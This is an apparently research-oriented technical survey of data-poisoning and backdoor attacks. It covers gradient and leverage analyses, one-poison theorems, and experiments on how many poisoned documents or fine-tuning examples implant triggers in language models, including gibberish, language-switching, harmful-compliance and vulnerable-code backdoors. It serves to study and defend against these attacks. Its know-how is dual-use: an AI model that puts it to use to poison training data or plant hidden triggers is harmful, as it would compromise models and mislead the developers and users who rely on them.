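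The estimates still have some value. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small language models with and without the sentences that carried a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence functions identified the removed sentences. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. The researchers also warn that scores for single examples can miss the effect of a group. This is a problem for studying poisoning, since attackers usually insert many examples that work together.

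### One training step in the last layer

A single step of gradient descent can be calculated exactly without any assumption about convexity. The last layer computes the logit of class $c$ as $z_c = \sum_j W_{cj} h_j + b_c$, where $h_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ in the layer before. For an example with label $y$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Its derivative with respect to $z_c$ is $p_c - 1$ if $c$ is the label and $p_c$ otherwise. This is the prediction error. Raising the weight $W_{cj}$ by a small amount raises $z_c$ by $h_j$ times that amount, so the chain rule gives

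$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{cj}} = (p_c - y_c)\, h_j$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. The push on a weight is the prediction error times the incoming activation.

Suppose that a poisoned example has the target class as its label, that the network gives this class a probability of 0.1, and that only one unit is active. The size of the error is then 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight from that unit to the target class rises by $0.1 \times 0.9 \times h$. The next time the network sees the same example, it multiplies the changed weight by $h$ again, so the example's own logit rises by

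$$0.1 \times 0.9 \times h^2$$

| Activation of the unit on the poisoned example | Change in the weight | Change in the example's own logit | Change for a clean input with activation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a tanh unit stays below this) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 6 (the ceiling of ReLU6) | 0.54 | 3.24 | 0.54 |
| 20 (possible with ReLU) | 1.8 | 36 | 1.8 |

The calculation leaves out the bias, which would add another 0.09 in every row. It also leaves out the other classes, whose logits fall in the same step, which widens the margin further.

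A rise of 36 is far more than is needed to fit the example. Its error is almost zero after the step, so further training on it barely changes the weights. But the changed weight remains, and any other input that produces an activation of 20 in that unit also gets 36 points added to its score for the target class. If the unit responds to a trigger, those are the inputs that contain the trigger. Clean inputs on which the unit outputs zero are unaffected, and those on which it outputs 1 gain only 1.8. A large activation therefore lets training fit the poison with a small change to the weights, which helps to preserve clean accuracy.

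When several units are active, $h^2$ becomes the sum of their squared activations, so a wide layer can produce a large total even if each unit is bounded. A layer with 400 tanh units, all close to 1 or −1, can therefore also move the logit by almost 36 in one step. Bounding the activations does keep a few units from dominating the result.

### What reduces the effect

Real training rarely produces a jump of 36 in the logit because training programs average the gradient over a batch. In a batch of 256 examples, a single poisoned example moves its own logit by 36/256, or about 0.14. The change at $h = 20$ is still 400 times the change at $h = 1$, but the poison needs many more steps to have the same effect, and clean examples can undo some of it between those steps.

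Normalisation limits how large $h$ can become. When layer normalisation comes directly before the last layer and $h$ has 512 activations, their squares add up to about 512 for every input (before the learned scale and shift). An example then can't change the last layer's weights more merely because all its activations are large, although it can still concentrate its signal in a few units. Batch normalisation sets a looser limit during training. In a fully connected layer with a batch of 256, no normalised value can exceed about 16, however extreme the original value was.

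Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient whose length exceeds a set limit. If the limit is 1 and only the weight in the example counts, an activation of 20 moves the logit by 2 instead of 36. Developers usually clip the gradient of the whole batch to keep training stable, but clipping each example's gradient separately can also defend against poisoning.

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so on the first step every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by roughly the learning rate. The example's own logit rises by 0.1 when $h = 1$ and by 2 when $h = 20$, so the increase is now proportional to $h$ rather than $h^2$.

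The calculation also assumes an activation of 20. The attacker chooses the image but cannot set the activation directly. In a network with random starting weights, no unit has learned to respond strongly to a particular patch, so training must first build that response in the earlier layers.

### Leverage and the breakdown point

Statisticians studied a similar problem long before deep learning. Least squares fits a line by minimizing the total squared vertical error. For the points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5), it gives a slope of 1. Adding a sixth point at (30, 0), which is 30 below that line, changes the slope to about −0.09. The new line passes about 0.4 above the added point and no longer follows the upward trend of the original five.

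A point at (3, −27) also lies 30 below the original line but is in the middle of the data. Adding it lowers the whole line by 5 and leaves the slope at 1. The two points have equal errors, so their effects differ only because of their horizontal positions.

A point's leverage is how far the fitted line moves at that point when the point moves up by 1. The distant point has a leverage of 0.99 and the central one 0.17. A least-squares line almost has to pass through a point with a leverage near 1, however high or low an attacker places it. In the last layer of a network, the activations act like the horizontal position, so an example with unusually large activations resembles a high-leverage point.

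An estimate has bounded influence if one example can shift it only by a limited amount, however extreme that example is. The average does not have bounded influence, because the influence function for an example with value $z$ is $z$ minus the average, which grows without limit. The median of a typical dataset does, because a value of a million shifts it no more than any other value on the same side of the median.

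In regression, limiting the error does not limit a point's influence on the slope. Huber's method, a common robust alternative to least squares, caps the effect of a large vertical error. But a point's effect on the slope is the capped error times its horizontal position, so a point far enough out horizontally still dominates the fit. A softmax classifier has the same weakness. Its prediction error cannot exceed 1, but the activation that multiplies the error has no upper limit if the units are ReLUs. Some robust regression methods limit the influence of distant points by giving them less weight. Capping activations would do something similar in a network, although a network learns its activations from the same data that the attacker has poisoned, while the horizontal positions in a regression are fixed.

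The breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that an attacker must replace to push an estimate arbitrarily far. It is one example out of $n$ for the average and for least squares, and about half the data for the median. This measure suits backdoors less well, because a backdoor attack can succeed while the network's weights remain ordinary in size and its answers to clean inputs remain correct.

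### Backdoors from one poisoned example

Under the conditions of the one-poison theorems, a single distant example is enough to plant a backdoor. The attacker does not see the clean training examples, but knows how many there are ($n$), the training settings, an upper limit $R$ on the length of any clean example (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and a limit $B$ on the size of the model's output. The attacker picks a random direction, places one example at distance $r$ along it, and labels it as the target class. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker later adds a multiple of this example to an input.

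In the linear case, the model scores an input $x$ as $f \cdot x$ and chooses the target class if the score is positive. Training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|f\|^2 + C \sum_i \max(0,\; 1 - y_i\, f \cdot x_i)$$

where each label $y_i$ is 1 or −1, and a larger $C$ means weaker regularisation. The theorem guarantees, with high probability, that the trained model scores the poisoned example at 1 or more if

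$$r > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + 4/C}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is an upper limit on the cosine similarity between the random direction and any clean example. It is usually small when inputs have many entries, because a random direction is then nearly at right angles to most other directions.

The proof compares the forces on the weights along the poison's direction. While the model scores the poisoned example below 1, that example pushes with strength $Cr^2$. The clean examples together can resist with at most $Cn\tau Rr$, and the penalty on the weights with at most 1. The push grows with $r^2$ and the resistance only with $r$, so if the poisoned example is long enough, the push exceeds the resistance and training raises the example's score to at least 1. The $r^2$ term corresponds to the squared activation in the last-layer calculation, with the length of the input in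 place of the activation. A clean input scores at least $-B$, so adding $B$ times the poisoned example as a trigger brings the total to at least zero.

The guarantee can require an extremely long poisoned example. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, the formula gives a length about 5,000 times that of the longest clean image. This uses $\tau = 0.1$, which holds for all the images with a probability above 99 per cent. Any check for extreme values would catch such an example. The length is so large because the proof allows for every clean example counteracting the poisoned one's effect as much as possible and in the same direction, which would hardly ever happen with real data.

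This resistance disappears if the attacker uses a direction in which the clean data have no component, such as a pixel that is black in every training image. The condition then becomes $r > 1/\sqrt{C}$, so the poisoned example must be longer than 1 when $C = 1$ and longer than 10 when $C = 0.01$. Stronger regularisation therefore forces the attacker to use a longer example. In this case, the best poisoned classifier and the best clean one also agree on every clean input, so clean accuracy cannot reveal the backdoor.

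A similar theorem holds for linear regression, where the attacker wants the model to output an exact number. The poisoned example changes the weights less as the model's prediction approaches the example's label. The attacker also has to query the trained model to set the strength of the trigger for each input.

The version for ReLU networks needs much stronger assumptions. The network has no biases, starts from random weights in very wide layers, and trains by an idealised, continuous form of gradient descent on squared error. The weights must also stay close to their starting values during training. This is called lazy training, and it poorly describes how many practical networks learn. Under these conditions, the network eventually gives a long enough poisoned example a score close to its label of 1.

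A separate theorem covers the trigger. A ReLU network without biases has the property that multiplying the input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha$ as well. For a poisoned example $x_p$, therefore,

$$f(x + \alpha x_p) = \alpha\, f\!\left(x_p + \tfrac{x}{\alpha}\right)$$

As $\alpha$ grows, $x/\alpha$ shrinks until the network's input is very close to the poisoned example $x_p$, for which it has learned a positive output. The result is positive for every clean input $x$ if the network's output does not change too abruptly around $x_p$.

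This proof depends on the activation function being unbounded, because the output of a tanh network does not scale with its input. A strong trigger could still push a tanh network's units to their limits in a pattern that favours the target class, but the theorem does not cover that case. Linear models are vulnerable even though they have no activation functions, so the theorems are at least as much about unusually large inputs as about ReLU.

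In experiments on seven datasets, the attack worked better than the formulas guarantee. The experiments included ReLU networks with three to five hidden layers, trained on two-class tasks such as telling vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10. One poisoned example made the classifiers give the attacker's answer on every test input with the trigger, with at most a modest loss of accuracy on clean inputs. For CIFAR-10, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean image, but the trigger was about four times that length and would probably not fit into an ordinary image file, where every pixel value has a fixed range. For Spambase, a collection of word counts from emails, both the poisoned example and the trigger stayed within the length of the clean data. None of the experiments used a network with bounded activation functions.

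### Backdoor learning curves

One-poison attacks use a single poisoned example with a large input. Cinà and colleagues studied the more usual case, in which 1 to 20 per cent of the training examples carry a trigger, and asked which models learn the backdoor fastest. They raised $\beta$, the weight that training gives the poisoned examples, from 0 to 1 and recorded the loss on triggered test inputs at each value. If the loss drops steeply near $\beta = 0$, the model learns the backdoor even when the poisoned examples have little weight. The slope of the loss curve at $\beta = 0$ is a sum of influence functions, one for each pair of a poisoned example and a triggered test input.

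They began with linear classifiers and support vector machines on pairs of classes, such as airplanes and frogs. Strongly regularised models learned the backdoor more slowly than weakly regularised ones. More poisoned data and larger or more visible triggers made the curves steeper. Some settings produced models that were accurate on clean inputs and mostly ignored the trigger, but there were fewer such settings when the trigger was stronger.

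As the linear classifiers learned the backdoor, their weights grew, and in a classifier of handwritten digits the largest weights appeared in the corner where the trigger was. Regularisation penalises this growth, which may be why it makes the backdoor harder to learn. A unit's contribution to a logit is its weight times its activation, so a limit on activations would restrict the other factor.

For deep networks the slope formula is unstable, as it is for influence functions generally. Cinà and colleagues instead trained each network with the poison at a small weight and compared its loss with that of an unpoisoned one. They fine-tuned pretrained versions of ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50 on ten classes of photographs:

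| Network | Passes through the data | Attack success rate, 5% poison | Attack success rate, 15% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 42% | 88% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 72% | 94% |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 53% | 89% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 81% | 95% |

The larger network and the longer training both made the attack more successful, especially with less poison. They also improved clean accuracy, from 95.9 per cent for the first network to 98.8 per cent for the last at 5 per cent poison, so a developer who trained less to weaken the backdoor would also lose clean accuracy. The slope was a poor predictor of the attack's success on these networks. At the smallest poison weight, ResNet-18 after 10 passes had a rescaled slope of 0.9955 at both poison fractions, but the attack succeeded on 42 per cent of triggered inputs at one fraction and 88 per cent at the other.

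## How many poisoned examples an attack needs

Cinà and colleagues expressed the amount of poison as a share of the training data, between 1 and 20 per cent. One person could prepare 500 photographs, which is 1 per cent of CIFAR-10's training set. But 1 per cent of a large language model's training text can be billions of words, and hardly any attacker could plant that much. The threat to such a model therefore depends on whether the number of poisoned examples an attack needs grows with the amount of clean data.

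### Poison count and poison fraction

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison fraction is their share of the training data. An attacker who plants 250 documents in a collection of 1 million has poisoned 0.025 per cent of it. If the collection grows to 100 million, the same 250 documents make up 0.00025 per cent. The attacker would then need 25,000 documents if the attack depends on the fraction, but still only 250 if it depends on the count. The larger collection would also give the attacker many more places to plant them.

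Either result is plausible, depending on how long training runs. If training makes a single pass through the data, each poisoned example contributes to one weight update. Adding clean data puts more steps between these updates but does not make the poisoned examples' contributions smaller, provided that the batch size stays the same. If the trigger never occurs in the clean data, training on clean examples should also do little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned ones. (Similarly, in the one-poison theorems, clean data with no component in the attacker's direction do not counteract the poison.) But if training continues until the average loss reaches its minimum, the fraction of poisoned examples matters because it determines how much they contribute to that average. Pretraining a language model is closer to the single-pass case.

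### Backdoors from 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights and biases). They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" amount. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

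Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The AI developer Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, calls this a denial-of-service attack because someone could put the phrase on a website to stop models from using the page. The researchers chose this attack partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests is hard to detect at that stage, because a model that has not yet learned to refuse will continue harmful text with or without the trigger.

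To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 held-out excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 corresponds to choosing every token from 50 equally likely options. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text had visibly deteriorated at that point.

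The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 or 500 at every model size, typically raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Earlier pretraining experiments, such as those by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, had let the attacker poison 0.1 per cent of the data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

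Results varied less between model sizes with 500 documents than with 250. In Anthropic's graphs, the final perplexity increases for the four models with 500 documents ranged from about 355 to 460. With 250, the smallest model responded last and reached only about 240, while the other three reached between 400 and 520. Three runs per size are too few to conclude much from that difference, but it gives no sign that larger models resisted better.

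The runs with half and twice the data separate the effect of clean data from that of model size. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of the amount of clean data. The two largest models began to respond after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the attacks on them with 100 documents may have only narrowly failed.

### How the poison is spread

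Souly and colleagues did not have the compute to pretrain a new model for every experiment, so they also resumed training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers publish saved copies from throughout training. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They inserted the trigger at a random point in a passage and replaced the next 300 tokens with their German translation.

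The researchers trained for 300 steps with poison fractions between 0.1 and 5 per cent. At every fraction, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far. The attack also needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained a lot of them. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, so some of the examples have little effect when many are in the same step. When they trained on nothing but poisoned batches, the attack needed about four batches of 1,024 examples, which is roughly 4,000 examples but only four steps.

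Those batches had the same effect whether they came after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of ordinary training. When training continued on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so they drew no general rule. Training on English answers to German questions, which directly contradicted the backdoor, removed it almost completely. The 250-document result therefore describes a model at the end of pretraining, and Souly and colleagues did not show that such a backdoor survives the training that turns the model into a product.

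### Poisoning during fine-tuning

An attacker might instead reach the smaller dataset used for fine-tuning, perhaps by infiltrating a contractor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model, to comply with harmful requests only when the requests contained a trigger. For each poisoned example, they also included a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. Harmless instructions made up the rest of the dataset. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined the attack success rate, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

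They searched for a formula that fitted these results and found

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86 \; n^{-0.86^{N}}$$

where $N$ is the poison count and $n$ is the size of the dataset. As $N$ grows, $0.86^N$ approaches zero, and any $n$ raised to a power close to zero is close to 1. The size of the dataset therefore matters less and less. Solving for an 80 per cent success rate gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Strictly, then, the count does increase, roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$. The researchers warn that small changes to the data or to the permitted operations could produce a different formula, so it is a poor guide to datasets far larger than those they tested.

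They repeated the German-language attack on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. In datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples. The learning rate had a larger effect than this hundredfold change in the amount of clean data. In the dataset of 1,000, raising the learning rate sixteenfold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

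The smallest count comes from a July 2026 demonstration by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University. She poisoned an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). According to Digital Trends, she first taught it to swap JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. She then needed only ten poisoned examples to make it reliably write code with a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands on someone else's machine. The process took about an hour and cost less than $100.

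Digital Trends does not report the model, the success rate or the number of clean examples she used. Ten poisoned examples is still a plausible number, because someone who fine-tunes a model personally can set the learning rate, repeat the examples many times and leave out clean data. An outsider who adds ten examples to another developer's dataset controls none of this, so the demonstration mainly concerns people who download modified models from strangers.

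### Exceptions to a constant count

In later fine-tuning experiments, the amount of clean data mattered more. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reply in German to anyone called Michael. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned the backdoor from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. With 500, adding clean data made the attack less successful once the average batch contained fewer than one poisoned example. With 1,500, the best attack success rate in each run stayed between 42 and 62 per cent, even with 400,000 clean examples. Treating the required number of poisoned examples as constant may therefore be a good approximation only when the attacker uses more than the bare minimum.

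Clean data could also help the attacker. In datasets of a fixed size, the attack success rate rose and then fell as the poison fraction increased. This fits what Souly and colleagues found about batches tightly packed with poisoned examples. Their explanation fits less well with another result in *Homeopathic Learning*. Batches of 16, 32 or 64 examples produced no successful attacks, even though smaller batches gave the model more training steps, so the number of steps on poisoned data cannot be the only factor.

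More complicated behaviour seems to require much more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines backdoors in models that carry out tasks, using a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. With 2,500 or 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack success rate never exceeded 1.4 per cent after pretraining or any later stage of training. When poison made up 0.1 per cent of the corpus, the rate reached 20 per cent at the end of training. These rates are generous because the measure allows 32 attempts at each task, and they come from a single run per setting.

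Even at a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, the attack succeeded only 0.2 per cent of the time right after pretraining. The success rate rose to 22.5 per cent after the first stage of fine-tuning, presumably because the model could not carry out the tasks before then. So later training does not always weaken a backdoor, and a test at the end of pretraining would have missed this one.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the 250-document result makes poisoning through web data more plausible, but does not establish that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues taught models to write gibberish, and their largest model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for behaviour such as writing insecure code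 or bypassing safety measures.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also poisons several sizes of language model with gibberish and language switching. It isn't a replication, though, because its scaling plots show how much the poison damages performance on clean text. They can't be used to determine how many documents a backdoor needs.

### Changing a model's answers without a trigger

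An attacker may want a model to repeat a falsehood to every user. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency, describes a Nature Medicine study in which Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated such an attack by planting false medical information in a widely used training dataset. In their main result, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 per cent) with about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation increased the model's harmful output by 4.8 per cent. The attack took little effort, since the team generated 150,000 such articles in a day.

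The poisoned models scored as well as before on standard language benchmarks, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models. Ordinary testing would have missed the damage. The 4.8 per cent figure is a modest rise in harmful answers, not an attack success rate. The gibberish backdoor, by contrast, changed the output drastically whenever the trigger appeared.

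*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measures how such an effect grows with the fraction of poisoned data. The attack added text in the form of public discussions that favoured one of two entities, and the test measured how often the model preferred that entity. A clean model with 65 million parameters preferred it 55.3 per cent of the time.

| Poison, as a share of tokens | Increase after pretraining | Increase after instruction tuning |
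|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.01% | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 0.1% | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |

A hundred times more poison produced about six times the effect after pretraining, with no sign of a threshold like the one between 100 and 250 documents. One possible reason is that the clean data include text about the entities, which counteracts the poison, but nothing about a made-up trigger phrase. If so, attacks on beliefs would become harder as the amount of clean data grows, even if attacks with rare triggers do not.

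### Larger models

The pretraining runs by Souly and colleagues do not directly show whether larger models are more vulnerable, because the larger models also trained on more clean data. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution of the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues find that explanation plausible and cite Bowen and colleagues, who concluded in 2024 that larger language models are more susceptible to poisoning. However, the runs by Souly and colleagues with half and twice the data suggest that dilution had little effect, at least over that fourfold range.

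Paxton-Fear also found that larger models were easier to compromise, though Digital Trends gives no measurements. Cinà and colleagues tested image classifiers and found that ResNet-50 learned the backdoor more easily than the smaller ResNet-18.

In the propaganda experiments, by contrast, instruction tuning removed more of the poison's effect from larger models. After pretraining, the effect was about the same in models of all sizes, especially at the higher poison fractions. After instruction tuning, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40 per cent of it, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15 per cent. Souly and colleagues discuss 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues, who found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they had inserted those backdoors after pretraining. The evidence is consistent with larger models learning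 a backdoor at least as easily as smaller ones, but it conflicts on whether they also retain it. No model pretrained in these experiments was close to the size of the leading commercial systems.

### Why the counts are not comparable

The published counts range from ten to tens of thousands, but they describe different attacks.

| Experiment | Poison | Share of the data | Intended change | Reported result |
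|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 250 documents | 0.00016% of tokens in the largest run | Gibberish after a trigger | Perplexity rise above 200 |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | 50–90 examples | 0.05–9% of examples | German after a trigger | Success above 80% |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | 2,500 documents | 0.0005% | Harmful action on a task | Success of at most 1.4% |
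| Alber, Yang and colleagues | About 2,000 articles | 0.001% of tokens | False medical claims, no trigger | 4.8% more harmful content |
| Paxton-Fear | 10 examples | Not reported | Vulnerable code | "Reliably", with no rate given |

Poisoned documents vary in length, so their number doesn't show how much poisoned text an attack used. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the medical articles about 500. If the shares in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* refer to tokens, its documents averaged 200, so 2,500 of them contained about as much text as the 250 gibberish documents. Anthropic points out that an attacker who can get one web page into a dataset could make the page longer. For that attacker, the number of documents hardly matters, and the difficulty is getting any page accepted.

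Attacks during fine-tuning need few poisoned examples partly because the model can already produce the intended behaviour. Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo could write German or answer a harmful question before anyone poisoned them, so the attack only had to connect that behaviour to a trigger. A newly initialised model has to learn the language as well. The number of examples also depends on the intended behaviour, the learning rate and any further training before the test, so a figure such as "250 documents" is hard to interpret without these details.

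### Trigger strength and the poison fraction

An attacker who can insert only a few poisoned examples might compensate by making the trigger stronger, for example by using a larger or more visible patch. Seddik and Seddik calculate how much stronger the trigger would have to be, using a model simple enough to solve exactly.

Their data consist of two clouds of points, one for each class, with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise around each centre. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of the source class, moves those points a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction, and gives them the label of the target class. The direction is the trigger, and $\alpha$ is its strength. Since $\pi$ is a fraction of one class, the share of all the training data is half as large. The classifier is a single quadratic neuron:

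$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \tfrac{k}{2}(u\cdot x)^2 + c$$

The model assigns an input to the source class if its score is positive and to the target class if it is negative. The first term of the score is an ordinary weighted sum. The second scales with the square of the input's position along a direction $u$, with a strength $k$ learned in training. Training minimises the average squared error over the whole distribution.

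Seddik and Seddik compare two versions of this neuron. One has no feature learning, so $k$ is zero and only the weighted sum remains. In the other, the neuron has learned a feature $u$ that points towards the trigger, with an adjustment for the shape of the noise. They assume that the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes.

Without feature learning, the poisoned points tilt the weights in the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered test input lies a distance $\alpha$ along that direction, so its score changes by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. For the attack to keep working as $\pi$ falls, $\pi\alpha^2$ has to stay the same, which gives

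$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}$$

With feature learning, training turns the squared term into a trigger detector. Its strength $k$ is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$ when there is little poison. The detector multiplies this by the squared position of the triggered input, which is about $\alpha^2$. The score therefore changes by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$, and

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}$$

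These relationships are the budget curves, which give the trigger strength an attacker needs at each poison fraction. If the attacker has 100 times less poison, the trigger must be $100^{1/2} = 10$ times stronger without feature learning, but only $100^{1/4} \approx 3.2$ times stronger with it. In a case where the best clean classifier is 93 per cent accurate and the attacker wants 60 per cent success, the formulas for small fractions give the following strengths, in multiples of the noise:

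| Poisoned fraction of the source class | Trigger strength without feature learning | Trigger strength with feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.01% | 135 | 13.8 |

In both versions, a small amount of poison has almost no effect on clean accuracy. The attack success rate also has the same upper limit in both, about 98.5 per cent here when the poison fraction is very small. Feature learning lets the attacker approach that limit with a weaker trigger but does not raise it.

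The direction $u$ does not have to point exactly at the trigger, although assuming that it does favours the attacker. When Seddik and Seddik trained $u$ along with everything else, its overlap with the trigger was between 0.64 and 0.95 of the maximum. At a poison fraction of 0.01 per cent, an overlap above about a tenth of the maximum is enough to make the squared term the easier route.

They also fitted the model to pairs of classes from three image collections, such as the handwritten digits 3 and 8 in MNIST. With 1 per cent of the source class poisoned and a trigger strength of 1, the attack success rate on MNIST was 0.97 with feature learning and 0.15 without it. Something besides the trigger detector probably contributed to this gap. The two classifiers also differed in clean accuracy (0.97 against 0.85), although the theory predicts that they should be equal. On synthetic data with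 the same settings, both attack success rates were 0.08, and a gap appeared only with stronger triggers, reaching 0.70 against 0.33 at a strength of 5.

Seddik and Seddik offer their theory as a mechanism for why the number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays nearly constant across language model sizes, but it explains only part of that finding. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, a given number of poisoned examples made up a fraction of the training data about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. Under the theory, a quadratic neuron would need a trigger about 2.2 times stronger to compensate, and a linear one a trigger 4.7 times stronger. Souly and colleagues used the same kind of trigger at every size and saw no loss of success. The theory also doesn't include the number of poisoned examples, because it assumes unlimited data and training that reaches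 the minimum loss.

The theory also has limited bearing on activation functions. The neuron's squared response is unbounded, and the factor of $\alpha^4$ depends on that response growing with the trigger. But the linear model's output is also unbounded, and the two versions differ in whether they learn a feature. Testing the effect of boundedness would require a neuron that learns the same feature but has a bounded response. Seddik and Seddik leave networks with a hidden layer and a general activation function to future work.

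## How backdoors produce large activations and margins

If an attacker puts a small trigger patch on a picture of a ship, nearly all the pixels are still evidence for "ship". The network outputs the attacker's target class only if the patch shifts the scores enough to outweigh the rest of the picture. The Pennsylvania State University group argues that a poisoned network therefore produces unusually large activations and an unusually large margin for the target class.

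### Overfitting to the trigger

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, attribute both effects to repetition. The genuine features of a class vary from one training image to the next. Photographs of birds, for instance, show different species from different angles and in different light. The trigger is the same in every poisoned example, so a network learns it easily from a small number of them. Training then overfits the trigger, so the network associates it with the label far more strongly than it does any genuine feature. According to the researchers, this raises the target class's logit, through units that respond very strongly to the trigger, and lowers the logits of all the other classes.

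Overfitting normally shows up as poor accuracy on new data, but this kind does not, because clean test images lack the trigger.

The researchers illustrate the idea with points on a plane. They drew 500 training points for each of three classes, added either 10 or 100 poisoned points, and trained a small network on each set. Both networks classified about 91 per cent of clean points correctly, and the attack success rates were 92 and 99 per cent. The researchers then computed each class's margin across the whole plane. The highest value, or maximum margin, was much larger for the target class than for the other two, and it stood out more with 100 poisoned points than with 10.

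In their 2023 paper on overfitting, which adds the claim about ReLU, Wang and colleagues support this account with a short derivation.

### The 2τ inequality

Let $f(x)$ be the target class's logit minus the source class's logit for an input $x$. Suppose that training has given every training example, clean or poisoned, a margin above some positive number $\tau$ in favour of its label. A clean source-class image $x_s$ then has $f(x_s) < -\tau$. The same image with a trigger $\delta$ added to its pixels has the target class as its label, so $f(x_s+\delta) > \tau$. Subtracting one from the other gives

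$$f(x_s+\delta) - f(x_s) > 2\tau$$

The trigger has to move the score by more than $\tau$ to cancel the source class's lead, and by more than $\tau$ again to give the target class a lead of its own. If the trigger is small, a first-order Taylor approximation treats the score as a straight-line function of the pixels near $x_s$:

$$f(x_s+\delta) \approx f(x_s) + \delta \cdot \nabla f(x_s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \nabla f(x_s) > 2\tau$$

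The gradient here is taken with respect to the pixels, not the weights. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the gradient must be longer than $2\tau/\|\delta\|$. If an attacker halves the strength of the trigger, the minimum gradient length needed to guarantee the same margin therefore doubles.

The approximation is exact for a linear model. If the logit of class $c$ is $w_c \cdot x$, the result becomes $(w_t - w_s)\cdot\delta > 2\tau$, and the trigger has the same effect on every picture. The approximation is much less accurate for a patch that replaces pixels, because some of those pixels change a lot.

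This step holds for any differentiable activation function, including bounded ones such as sigmoid and tanh, and the version without the gradient holds for any classifier. ReLU has no derivative at zero, but this rarely matters in practice. In a tanh network with a backdoor and the same training margins, the trigger must also move the score by more than $2\tau$. Larger weights or more units could produce this change.

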